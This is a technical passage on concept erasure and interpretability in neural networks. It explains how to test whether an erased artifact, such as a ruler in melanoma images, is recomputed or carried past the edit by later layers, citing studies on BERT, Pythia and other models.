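### Traces of the artifact and features that merely predict it

Edge texture from the ruler's ticks is a remaining trace of the ruler, and it would disappear if someone removed the ruler from the photograph. The hospital's colour cast would stay, because it only predicts the ruler. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) makes the same distinction, counting a feature as derived from a concept if changing the concept in the input changes the feature.

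A probe trained on ordinary labelled images cannot show whether the ruler causes a feature or a hospital's habits cause both the ruler and the feature. The probe learns from pairs of states and labels, and the feature can have the same statistical relation to the label in either case.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can give weight to other features even when the concept's own features predict the label perfectly. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. The result holds when the other features also separate the examples closest to the boundary.

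For example, let r be +1 or +3 with a ruler and −1 or −3 without. Its sign is always correct. Let the colour c match the ruler when r is ±1 and contradict it when r is ±3. A probe that uses only r has a margin of 1. With equal weights on r and c, the margin rises to √2:

(1 + 1)/√2 = (3 − 1)/√2 = √2

This is the largest possible margin, so the probe relies on colour as much as on the ruler, although it does not need colour. If the clinic projects out this probe's direction, the ruler coordinate becomes (r − c)/2, which is 0 where r was ±1 but still ±2 where r was ±3. The edit also mixes part of the ruler signal into the colour coordinate.

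If doctors tend to place rulers next to lesions that worry them, a lesion's size and border also predict whether the image contains a ruler. A probe that still predicts the ruler after the edit may be using features that a melanoma classifier needs, and erasing them would make the classifier worse. Pairs of images that differ only in the artifact avoid this problem. Fel and colleagues estimated their background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both a land and a water background, so that differences between the birds cancelled out.

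### The conjecture on nonlinear erasure

An engineer could also erase the nonlinear traces by replacing every state with the same constant, but this would erase the information about the lesion too. *LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, any tractable edit that stops a general nonlinear adversary from recovering an artifact will also destroy other content. The paper suggests that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it.

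In their worst case, a hidden state could contain the label in encrypted form. Under standard assumptions about computational hardness, an engineer without the key could not feasibly decode the label, and so would not know what to change. A later layer with the key in its weights could still use the label.

The conjecture is unproven, and it concerns a stronger adversary than the clinic faces. The clinic only has to protect the decision against the remaining layers of one classifier with fixed weights. These layers are unlikely to contain a decryption algorithm, but they can compute absolute values, products and lengths, which were enough in every example above.

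Later work is consistent with the conjecture but does not settle it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions, so stronger protection leaves fewer dimensions for other information. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) combines LEACE with covariance matching and repeated nonlinear edits, and reports less leakage than earlier methods when damage to other concepts is held to the same limit.

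Some nonlinear edits can add information about the artifact. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes this problem in a quadratic version of LEACE, which equalises covariances as well as means. This version applies a different map to each group, so the shape of the edited data can reveal which map was used. Ordinary LEACE computes h' from h alone, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot add information about the artifact. That guarantee does not hold when the edit also receives the label.

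The conjecture has an exception for data from a known process, where an engineer may be able to break the causal link between the artifact and the image. For example, Rane and colleagues pasted a synthetic lens into melanoma images, and leaving out that step removes every trace of the lens. A clinic can't do this with photographs that contain real rulers, because the rulers weren't added in a separate step.

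## Measuring how much returns after an edit at one layer

Later layers can recompute an artifact from information that an edit leaves in place. How much they recompute depends on their weights, so an engineer has to measure it. In a recovery test, the engineer trains new probes on the layers after the edit and measures how well they predict the artifact. In an output test, the engineer changes the artifact in the input and measures how much the model's prediction changes.

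### The recovery test

Suppose the clinic erases the ruler at layer i of its melanoma classifier. The recovery test has five steps:

1. Fit the eraser on the hidden states at layer i, using images with and without a ruler.
2. Run a second set of labelled images through the network with the edit switched on, and save the hidden states at layer i and at every later layer j.
3. Train a fresh linear probe at each of these layers on part of the saved states, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
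4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 without the edit.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a random projection that removes as many dimensions as the eraser does.

The probes have to be trained on the edited states because the erased information may return along a different direction, which a probe trained on unedited states could miss.

A probe's accuracy means little without two reference points. The lower one is the majority rate M, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The upper one is the accuracy of a probe at the same layer of the unedited network. Together they give the share of the artifact's readability that has returned at layer j:

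recovered share = (A_edited − M) / (A_unedited − M)

If the ruler appears in half of the images and the probe is 95% accurate without the edit and 80% accurate with it, the recovered share is (80 − 50)/(95 − 50), or about 67%. The majority rate matters most when one label dominates. For example, a probe for named entities at the last layer of the language model BERT is 93.53% accurate, but always guessing the most common label is 86.09% accurate, so a fall of five points would remove about two thirds of the probe's gain over that baseline.

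The random projection in step 5 shows whether later probes do worse because the edit removed the artifact or because any edit of that rank disturbs the network. When the eraser removes a single dimension, this control is weak, because a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions contains on average only 1/768 of the variance. The LEACE edit for a binary artifact moves the states by a mean squared distance of

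|δ|² / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

while projecting centred states along a random unit vector r moves them by rᵀΣr. Scaling the random edit until the two distances match makes the comparison fairer.

### The output test

To measure the artifact's influence on the decision, the clinic needs pairs of images that differ only in the ruler. It can paste a ruler into images without one, or paint over the ruler in images that have one. Let s be the melanoma score before the network converts it to a probability. The ruler's effect is

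E = average of [s(with ruler) − s(without ruler)]

The clinic computes E with and without the edit. If it falls from 2.0 to 0.5, a quarter of the effect remains.

A pasted ruler also covers some skin, so a useful control is to paste a plain strip of the same size in the same place. The clinic should average the absolute differences, because a ruler that raises some scores and lowers others can have an average effect of zero.

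The two-coordinate example shows why a probe can't replace this test. A fresh probe could predict the artifact perfectly after either version of the next block, although the edit halved the artifact's effect on the score in one version and left it unchanged in the other. The probe would be just as accurate if the classifier head ignored the coordinate, in which case the artifact would never have affected the score.

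The output test can't replace the probes either. It covers only the rulers and images the clinic tried, and a retrained head could start to use information the current head ignores. It also doesn't show where in the network the artifact returned.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used a different output test because a word's part of speech can't be deleted from a sentence the way a ruler can be deleted from a photograph. They kept the input fixed, erased a property from BERT's hidden states, and compared the predicted words before and after. A small change in the predictions can mean that the network never used the property, or that later layers restored it. The clinic's test avoids this ambiguity because it varies the artifact while the edit is applied.

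The BERT results show that a probe can read information from a layer even when the model does not rely on it there. At the last layer, a probe predicted whether a word begins a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing this information changed word-prediction accuracy from 94.00% to 94.21%, so the model did not need it at that layer. Across six grammatical properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure on the output, although six properties are too few to rule one out.

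### Recovery in BERT

Elazar and colleagues also ran the recovery test on the 12-layer BERT-base. They used iterative nullspace projection to remove directions until the last classifier scored within one percentage point of the majority rate. They then ran the remaining layers on the projected states and trained a new probe at each one.

Their main example was coarse part of speech, with 12 classes such as noun, verb and determiner. They tested it in two settings. In the unmasked setting, BERT receives the whole sentence, including the word whose state the probe uses. In the masked setting, a mask token replaces that word, so BERT must infer the word from context.

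| Setting | Layer of the erasure | Accuracy of later probes |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | One of the first seven | 5.72 to 12.69 points below the unedited model |
| Unmasked | A later layer | 16.57 to 46.39 points below the unedited model |
| Masked | Layer 2 | 32.7% to 42.1%, against a majority rate of 31.76% |

Without an edit, the probe at the last layer was 92.34% accurate in the unmasked setting. Relative to that figure, 79% to 91% of the readability returned after edits at early layers, but only 23% to 73% after edits at later layers. These shares are approximate because the accuracy without an edit varies somewhat between layers.

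A plausible reason for the high recovery is that an unmasked word usually determines its own part of speech. The erasure removes the directions that separate nouns from verbs, but it may leave enough information about the word's identity for later layers to work out the class again. An early edit also leaves more layers to do this. At a masked position, the model has no word identity to start from. In the unmasked setting, all four properties tested were harder to recover after erasure in the upper layers. In the masked setting, the effect of depth varied by property. Early erasure hindered recovery most for part of speech and named entities, late erasure for the beginnings of phrases, and both for the ends of phrases. Elazar and colleagues leave the cause open.

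Two features of the experiment limit what these figures show about recomputation. First, the edit did not cover every token. BERT adds special tokens at the start of the input and at the end of each sentence, and Elazar and colleagues did not project the states of these tokens. The projection acts on the output of a whole layer, so the skip connections of the word tokens cannot carry the original state past it. But attention can still copy information about the sentence that reached the special tokens in earlier layers. A few special tokens are unlikely to store the part of speech of every word. But recording whether an image contains a ruler takes only one bit, which an unedited class token in an image transformer could easily hold.

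Second, they compared the later probes with the unedited model but reported a random-projection control only for word prediction. At the last layer, their method removed 264 directions to erase coarse part of speech. Low recovery could therefore partly reflect general damage to the hidden states.

The effects on word prediction fit the recovery results. In the unmasked setting, erasing part of speech reduced accuracy most at layer 11, by 40.99 percentage points, although probes could predict part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Later layers recovered much less of the property after such late edits. In the masked setting, erasure did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could predict part of speech accurately only towards the end of the network. Editing only where the probe was most accurate would therefore have missed the effect around layer 3.

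Averaging also obscures large differences between types of words. After erasure at the last layer in the masked setting, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.29% to 16.64%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.91% to 34.26%. For the same reason, the clinic should report the ruler's effect separately for melanomas and harmless lesions.

### How the erasure method affects the test

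Iterative nullspace projection removes so many directions that it can be hard to tell what caused a change in the output. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the word-prediction test with three methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the mean state of that class and the mean of all others. *LEACE* proves that mean projection can also make the states linearly guarded.

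The table gives word-prediction accuracy on unmasked BERT, which is 94.12% without any edit. Dependency labels describe a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

| Erased property | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after as many random projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | Iterative nullspace projection | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| Dependency labels | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |
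| Dependency labels | LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% |
| Fine part of speech | Iterative nullspace projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.86% |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% |
| Coarse part of speech | Iterative nullspace projection | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% |
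| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% |

For dependency labels and fine part of speech, random projections did more damage than iterative nullspace projection, so the drop in accuracy can't show that BERT used either property. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions leaves nothing, and the model predicts the same word every time. With the other two methods, the random control barely changes the output, and most of the drop comes from the directions that separate the classes.

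The random-projection control can reverse a conclusion. For fine part of speech, Elazar and colleagues removed 585 directions and measured 12.31% accuracy after erasure, against 56.47% after random projections, which suggested that BERT relied on the property. When the experiment was repeated, erasure required removing 765 directions, and the random projections did more damage than the erasure.

Fresh probes for dependency labels were only 14.33% accurate after mean projection or LEACE, close to the majority rate of 11.44%, so the smaller drops after these methods are unlikely to mean that they removed too little. To check whether an edit had removed more than the property, both groups of researchers restored the correct label by attaching a vector for it to each edited state, then trained a new output layer on the result. For dependency labels, the model's accuracy rose to 87.06% after iterative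 nullspace projection, 96.75% after mean projection and 96.58% after LEACE. The last two exceed the original 94.12%, but Elazar and colleagues found that the label and the extra training together also raised the accuracy of a model without any erasure by 3 to 4 points. After iterative nullspace projection, accuracy stayed below the original, so the edit had removed other information as well.

If the edit lowers accuracy on lesions, the clinic can use the same control to diagnose the cause. It can attach the ruler label to the edited states and retrain only the output layer. If accuracy stays low, the edit probably removed features of the lesions. The clinic should not deploy this retrained classifier, because it takes the ruler label as an input.

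### A single projection in Pythia-70M

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, ran a similar experiment on Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. They erased what they call a memorization signature, a sign that the model had memorised a text. To detect it, they trained a probe to distinguish memorised passages, such as software licences, from paraphrases that the model had not memorised, then tested it on a passage and paraphrase left out of the probe's training data. They calculated the gap between the probe's accuracy on this test and the accuracy of the same procedure on two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. A positive gap means that memorised passages share something that the probe can recognise in a memorised passage it was not trained on.

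Projecting the probe's direction out of the residual stream at depth 4 reduced the gap there from +0.643 to +0.161, but the gap had partly recovered by depth 6. The model could still recite the passages. Its average log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116 nats for any passage, so each token kept at least about 89% of its former probability on average.

An earlier version of the paper gives the gap at each depth. Its values come from a different run of the analysis, with a lower gap at depth 4 before the edit, so they should not be combined with the figures above.

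| Depth | Gap without the edit | Gap with the edit at depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.369 | +0.369 |
| 4 | +0.443 | −0.193 |
| 5 | +0.432 | +0.101 |
| 6 | +0.372 | +0.417 |

Here the signature returns completely within two layers. It returns in both versions, but the exact amount is uncertain because the versions differ and the pool has only seven passages.

The projection also removed only one probe direction, which generally leaves part of the difference between the group means. In a related experiment, Rupa and Andy had to fit and remove four directions before the probe's accuracy fell below 0.55. Some of the signal at depths 5 and 6 may therefore have remained linearly readable at depth 4 after the projection. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would rule this out.

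The earlier version also includes a random control for the output. Subtracting twice the probe's unit vector from the states lowered recall by 0.190 nats per token, and subtracting twice a random unit vector lowered it by 0.178. When the vectors were multiplied by four instead, the drops were 0.954 and 0.745. So most of the damage to recall came from disturbing the states at all, though the comparison used only one random vector.

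Another control, an untrained copy of the model with random weights, had an average gap across layers of +0.188, compared with +0.323 in the trained model. At depth 6, the untrained model's gap was −0.042 and the trained model's was +0.241. Early layers can therefore make a property readable without having learned anything about it. The clinic could use an untrained copy of the melanoma classifier to measure how much of a ruler's readability comes from the architecture alone.

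### When a probe scores below chance

A probe for a binary artifact that is wrong on every image is as informative as one that is always right, because anyone can reverse its predictions. Rupa and Andy found such reversals after applying their own training method, which suppresses the signature at several depths. In a small test model, a probe at depth 4 had an accuracy of 0.189, which looks like thorough erasure. With its predictions reversed, it was 81.1% accurate. They therefore recommend the corrected accuracy:

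A_corrected = max(A, 1 − A)

In a comparison of raw and corrected scores for ten models or edits, the correction changed the highest score in only three, all from that training method. Reversals may therefore be rarer after an ordinary projection, but checking for them takes no extra work.

The correction replaces any accuracy below one half with one minus that accuracy, which raises the average score expected by chance. Suppose a useless probe classifies each of seven held-out passages correctly with probability one half. Its average accuracy is 0.5 before the correction and 0.656 after it. With 30 passages, the corrected average is 0.572. With seven passages, the probe gets at least six right or at least six wrong in 12.5% of cases, and either result gives a corrected accuracy of at least 6/7.

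The right comparison is therefore a permutation null. The engineer shuffles the artifact labels, trains and scores the probe again, and repeats this a few hundred times. The original score is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. If the engineer reports the best score over several layers, they must also take the best score over those layers in each shuffled run. Rupa and Andy ran 200 shuffles on Pythia-70M and obtained a 95th percentile of 0.929 for the highest corrected score over depths 2 to 6, so even a score of 0.9 would not be evidence that the signature remained.

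With 1,000 independent test images, the corrected average of a useless probe is only about 0.513. But the number of independent cases can be much smaller than the number of images. If the clinic has several photographs of each patient, and each patient's photographs share a label, it should shuffle the labels between patients.

### Separate images for the eraser and the probe

A probe trained and scored on the images used to fit LEACE can't have a lower cross-entropy than a constant prediction, because the edit makes the group means exactly equal on those images. Checking this is a good test for programming errors, but it doesn't show whether the edit works on new images.

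The difference can be large. Suppose the states with and without a ruler follow normal distributions with the same covariance, and their means are D standard deviations apart along the direction that separates them best. If the clinic fits the eraser to n images, half of them with a ruler, and each state has d coordinates, the squared sampling error in the estimated difference is about N = 4d/n. On new images, the means are still

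√(D²N / (D² + N))

standard deviations apart after the edit. With D = 3, the best linear probe is 93% accurate before the edit. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, which gives these results:

| Images used to fit the eraser | Accuracy of the best linear probe on new images |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 56% |

The artifact is still readable at the edited layer, and no later layer has recomputed anything. The recovery test should therefore include a probe at layer i on new images. If this probe already beats the permutation null, the clinic needs more images to fit the eraser before it can interpret the results at later layers. For comparison, Elazar and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for 768-dimensional states.

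Splitting the eraser's own images into a training part and a test part for the probe causes a different error. Let p be the share of images in the training part, and let δ_train and δ_test be the differences between the group means in the two parts. If both parts contain the same proportion of rulers, the edit forces

p·δ_train + (1 − p)·δ_test = 0

With an 80/20 split, any difference that remains in the training part appears in the test part four times as large and with the opposite sign. The probe learns the training difference, so its accuracy on the test part tends to fall below one half. The corrected accuracy would then make this by-product of the split look like evidence that the artifact remains. The clinic avoids both errors by using separate images for fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing it, with all photographs of a patient in the same set.

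### Running the tests on an image classifier

The BERT and Pythia figures are a poor guide to choosing a layer in a melanoma classifier, because a word's identity largely determines its part of speech, while a ruler may leave fewer or weaker traces once an edit has removed its main direction. Fel and colleagues' experiment on DINOv2 is closer to the clinic's case. The background quickly reappeared in that experiment, which suggests that a late edit in an image network does not necessarily prevent erased information from returning.

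The clinic can test every possible edit site between the blocks of a ResNet-50. The network has 16 blocks, so this requires 16 erasers, 16 probes at the edited layers and 120 probes at later ones. Because the network's weights stay fixed, the clinic needs to run each set of images only once per edit site and can train all the later probes on the saved states. Averaging the states over image locations makes the probes faster to train, but it can hide a ruler that changes the states at only a few locations. The clinic should also train some probes on the states at individual locations.

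## Telling recomputed information from information carried past the edit

When a probe finds the artifact again after an edit, the engineer needs to know how it returned. If it bypassed the edit, the engineer has to move or widen the edit. If later layers recomputed it, the edit can stay where it is, but the engineer has to add another one in a later layer. Each block in a residual network ends by adding the branch's output to what came through the skip connection, so the engineer can measure the two separately.

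### Splitting the covariance at each addition

For a block h_next = h + F(h) and an artifact label z,

Cov(h_next, z) = Cov(h, z) + Cov(F(h), z)

This holds exactly, even when the branch F is nonlinear, because the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances. For an artifact that is either present or absent, each term is proportional to a difference between group means, which gives the earlier equation δ_next = δ_h + δ_F. The covariance form also covers graded artifacts, such as the visible length of a ruler.

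If the engineer has applied LEACE to the sum just before this block, Cov(h, z) is zero. Any covariance with z after the block must then come from F(h), the branch's output.

The same reasoning extends over several blocks. Suppose the edit follows block i, and let d_k be the difference between the group means in the output of branch k, measured with the edit switched on. After block j the difference is

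δ_j = d_{i+1} + d_{i+2} + … + d_j

The share of block k in what returned is

share_k = (d_k · δ_j) / |δ_j|²

The shares add up to 1, and the blocks with the largest shares wrote most of the returning signal. In most transformers, attention and the feed-forward layer get separate shares. On new images, the eraser leaves a remainder δ_i, which also belongs in the sum.

In the two-coordinate example, the edited state is (0, u) and the branch writes |u| − 2 into the first coordinate. Now suppose the clinic had instead left the incoming state (a, u) alone and projected the first coordinate out of the branch output. Either way, the block outputs the same four states, so no probe on the sum can distinguish the two cases. The separate terms can:

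| Edit | Difference in the skip | Difference in the branch output | Difference in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum before the block | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Branch output only | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

Shares can be negative or larger than 1. If a second block subtracts half of the first coordinate, d is (2, 0) for the first block and (−1, 0) for the second. The final difference is (1, 0), and the shares are 2 and −1. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this kind of cancellation in a four-layer language model. Six of the eight attention heads in the third layer together removed about 91% of what one head in the first layer had written, by writing its opposite. When the researchers removed the first head's output from the values that these six heads copy, 91% of that output was still present after the third layer,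 compared with 12% normally. The six heads were therefore responding to the first one, and an engineer who looked at only the first head or only the six would overestimate their effect on the model's output.

The decomposition identifies which branch wrote the artifact, but not whether that branch recomputed it from the edited state or copied it from a token or long skip connection that the edit didn't cover.

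### Normalisation and ReLU after the addition

BERT normalises after each addition, and this breaks the identity. Let s be the factor by which the normalisation multiplies a given state. Leaving aside its centring and learned parameters, which are affine, the block computes

h_next = s·h + s·F(h)

The first term can covary with the artifact even if h does not, because s differs from image to image. In the earlier example with the state (0, u, 1), the third coordinate was constant before normalisation and separated the groups afterwards. An engineer who applied the identity to the normalised states would find a nonzero skip term and mistake it for a bypass. The solution is to apply the identity to the sum before normalisation, then measure separately how much normalisation changes the difference between the group means.

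In a standard ResNet, a ReLU follows the addition. Since ReLU(t) = t + ReLU(−t), the difference after the block is

δ_next = δ_h + δ_F + δ_cut

where δ_cut is the difference between the groups in the average amount that the ReLU cuts off. Some blocks apply a convolution to the skip. This is a linear map, so it keeps a zero difference at zero, but the engineer has to pass the contributions of all earlier blocks through it before adding them up.

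### Probing the skip and the branch separately

The next test is to train new probes on the skip, the branch output and their sum. If the probe on the skip succeeds, the artifact bypassed the edit or the eraser was poorly fitted. The remedy is to move the edit to the sum or, if the edit is already there, to refit the eraser. If the probes succeed only on the branch output and the sum, the branch wrote the artifact, and the clinic needs another eraser after that addition. If the probes succeed on the skip and the branch output but not on the sum, the two cancel, and editing only one of them would make the artifact readable in the sum again.

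As with whole layers, a successful probe on a single head does not show that the model's predictions depend on that head. Zhang and colleagues probed the 12 attention heads in the first block of their astronomy model for the spatial extent of galaxies. The best head's output explained 77% of the variance in spatial extent on its own, but the other 11 heads together also explained 77%. Zeroing the best head changed the R² of the model's predictions of redshift (a proxy for distance) by less than 0.002, whether the galaxies were compact or extended. Zeroing the head with the weakest probe for spatial extent lowered R² by 0.052. The model did use spatial extent, though. When the researchers replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, R² fell from 0.931 to 0.556.

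In the erasure experiment, the skip connection contributed no covariance to the average over tokens, so the next block's attention branch must have written all the covariance that returned. A probe then explained 90.9% of the variance in spatial extent, almost the same as the 91.2% without the edit.

### Comparing the returned direction with the erased one

A skip connection that passes its input on unchanged also preserves the artifact's direction. The engineer can therefore compute the cosine between the difference δ_i before the edit and the difference δ_j that a later layer shows with the edit on:

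cos θ = (δ_i · δ_j) / (|δ_i| |δ_j|)

A cosine near zero rules out a plain copy along the skip connection. A high cosine doesn't prove a copy, because later layers can recompute an artifact along its original direction, as the branch in the two-coordinate example does with a cosine of 1. A new direction doesn't prove recomputation either, since attention multiplies what it copies from other tokens by learned matrices, which can change its direction. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels shows what cosine to expect by chance.

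The result also determines how to make the second edit. If the artifact returns along the direction already erased, the engineer can project out that direction again after the block that wrote it. Otherwise, the engineer has to fit a new eraser at that point, using states that *LEACE* has already edited at the earlier layer.

In Zhang and colleagues' erasure experiment, a probe for spatial extent at the end of the encoder did nearly as well as without the edit (91.3% against 93.6%), but a probe for redshift explained 86.5% of the variance instead of 91.8%. When the experiment instead erased a direction fitted to shuffled labels, the redshift probe still explained 90.8%. Whatever information had returned after the real edit did not fully replace what the edit removed.

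### Tracing features from layer to layer

Comparing directions can also show where a network normally creates a feature. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, did this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and each direction in the dictionary is a feature. For a feature after a given layer, the method looks for the most similar direction in the state before the layer, in the attention output and in the feed-forward output:

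- If only the earlier state has a close match, the layer probably passed the feature on.
- If the earlier state and a branch both have one, the branch probably processed an existing feature.
- If only a branch has one, the feature is probably new at this layer.

Laptev and colleagues tested these matches in the language model Gemma 2 2B by removing a feature's closest match and checking whether the feature disappeared. Removing the closest match worked better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. Removing one match weakened the feature less when several were active than when only one was, which suggests that information reached the feature by more than one path. They also tried to suppress a scientific theme in generated text, and editing a layer and all earlier ones worked better than editing that layer alone.

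An artifact that bypasses an edit resembles the first case, and a recomputed artifact resembles the third. But the method compares dictionaries fitted to the unedited network, so it shows where features usually arise, not what happened after a particular edit. A clinic could use it to choose candidate blocks, then measure d_k at those blocks with the edit on. Newer training methods may make the matches more reliable. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) trains the features at each layer to predict those at the next. In eight language models, features in adjacent layers corresponded more closely with this method than with comparable ones.

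### Extending the edit to all positions

If the clinic edited only the class token or one corner of the image, it should repeat the recovery test with the edit at every position, including special tokens such as those Elazar and colleagues left unprojected in BERT. If the artifact no longer returns, attention or convolutions had copied it from unedited positions, and the clinic should keep the wider edit. If it still returns, the later layers recomputed it.

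Blocking positions one at a time can hide this route. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives an example with three positions that have values 1, 1 and 0 and attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the attention output is 1. If an engineer removes the first position's score, the softmax shifts that position's weight to the second so that the weights still add up to 1, and the output is still 1. A ruler usually covers several image patches, so cutting attention to any one of them could have just as little effect.

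An edit fitted to an average, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, can leave linear differences at individual positions even when it is applied at every position. Fitting a separate eraser at each position would show whether the recovery depends on these differences.

### Replacing a branch's output

The most direct test uses pairs of images, x with the ruler and x° without it. The engineer runs both with the edit on and records the output of branch k for x°, then runs x again with that output in place of the branch's own. If the artifact no longer appears at later layers, branch k was needed to bring it back, and an eraser belongs after that block.

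In the two-coordinate example, suppose the edited states are (0, 3) for x and (0, 1) for x°. The branch writes +1 for x and −1 for x°. The replacement makes the first coordinate −1 for both images, which removes the recovered information. If the clinic had edited only the branch output, the branch would contribute 0 for both images, so the replacement would change nothing and the skip connection would still carry the artifact forward.

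If replacing one branch has no effect, another branch may have written the artifact as well. The engineer can then replace all the branches after the edit at once, which leaves only what the skip carries:

h_j(x) − h_j(x°) = h_i'(x) − h_i'(x°)

Here h_i' is the edited state after block i. Individual pairs can still differ, because LEACE equalises only the group means. But if the average difference remains large, the artifact bypassed the edit or the eraser doesn't fit these images.

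When several branches write the same information, it helps to run the replacement in the opposite direction, inserting a branch's output for x into the run on x° and checking whether the artifact appears. Zhang and colleagues used both directions to find where images improve redshift predictions. They gave each galaxy the image of another galaxy, which lowered R² to −0.13. Restoring only the first block's original contribution brought R² back to 0.931. Inserting that block's contribution from the wrong image into an otherwise normal run lowered R² to −0.11.

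Replacing single connections was less informative. Replacing the connection from the most important head to any one of four later heads accounted for at most 7% of its effect. For the dustiest galaxies, fixing the outputs of all four accounted for only 3%. The rest may have passed through feed-forward layers, through many weak connections or directly along the residual stream. Failing to find a single responsible branch therefore doesn't show that the artifact bypassed the edit.

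### Self-repair after the removal of a component

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues had found a related effect when they removed whole components from a language model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes their tests of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for other prompts, then measured each later layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the score of the predicted word without passing through other layers. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made layer 20 contribute more. Some late feed-forward layers had been lowering the predicted word's score, and they lowered it less after the replacement. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a suspected cause of the effect that randomly disables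 parts of a network during training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE_head

where Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next word and ΔDE_head is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied so much between heads and words that they reject any fixed percentage. Sometimes the score even rose after the removal.

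Part of the compensation needs no later branch. If S and S' are the factors by which the final normalisation divides the state before and after the removal, then with no other later changes

Δlogit = (S/S' − 1)·logit + (S/S')·ΔDE_head

Removing a head often makes the state shorter, so the normalisation enlarges everything that remains. If the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S' = 1.02, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this a rough estimate because the ratios vary widely and they capped them between 0 and 100%. An erasing edit can also shorten states. The clinic can separate this effect from the effects of later branches by holding the normalisation factors at their unedited values.

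Self-repair is only indirect evidence for recomputation after erasure, because removing a component leaves its inputs in the residual stream. McGrath and colleagues' simplified model makes this clear:

y = x + f(x, u)

Here x is the output of the first component, which normally equals the input u. The second component, f, still receives u, so it can add nothing while x equals u and add u when someone sets x to zero. Rushing and Nanda suggest the same explanation for real models, in which the signal that a task needs doing stays in the stream and a later head responds to it. Erasure instead edits the state that all later layers read, so those layers can rebuild the artifact only from the traces that remain. McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether features, and not only output scores, recover in this way.

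The evidence is more direct for pruning. If the clinic zeroes the units that detect the ruler, the image features those units used remain, and later units can detect the ruler from them. Such backups are hard to find in the intact network. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for known backup heads in GPT-2 Small by measuring which heads became more important after they removed the main ones. Their ranking placed a backup head above a non-backup head in 94% of pairs, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The clinic should likewise run its replacement tests with the edit applied, and repeat them after each further edit.

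### Does the network react to the edit?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is not a reaction to damage. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they varied the strength λ of the true/false signal in one or two neurons. At λ = 1 the signal had its normal value, at 0 it was absent, and at −1 it had the value for the opposite answer. Over this range, the contribution of a later component followed an approximately straight line:

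E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 components already counteracted the signal in the intact model, so they counteracted it less when it was weakened. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the cases the researchers checked. This is much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, although the two studies used different models, tasks and measures. The straight-line result comes mainly from one task, and the researchers had selected the 81 components for weights that favoured or suppressed words related to truth.

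The same idea helps to interpret a branch that writes more of the artifact after an edit. Suppose a branch writes 0.3 because of the ruler's ticks and subtracts 0.4 times the incoming artifact coordinate. When the coordinate is 0.6, the branch writes 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06. After the edit, the coordinate is 0 and the branch writes 0.3. Its output is five times larger, but the part it computes from the ticks hasn't changed. The clinic can check this by removing only half of the coordinate, which should give an output of 0.18. If the measurements lie on a line, the line's value at a coordinate of zero is the amount the branch recomputes, and its slope is the branch's response to the coordinate.

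These measurements apply only while the weights stay fixed. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one attention head in GPT-2 increased during fine-tuning, possibly because more backup heads developed. A clinic that retrains its classifier after an edit should therefore repeat the tests.

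## Erasing at every layer: the concept scrubbing procedure

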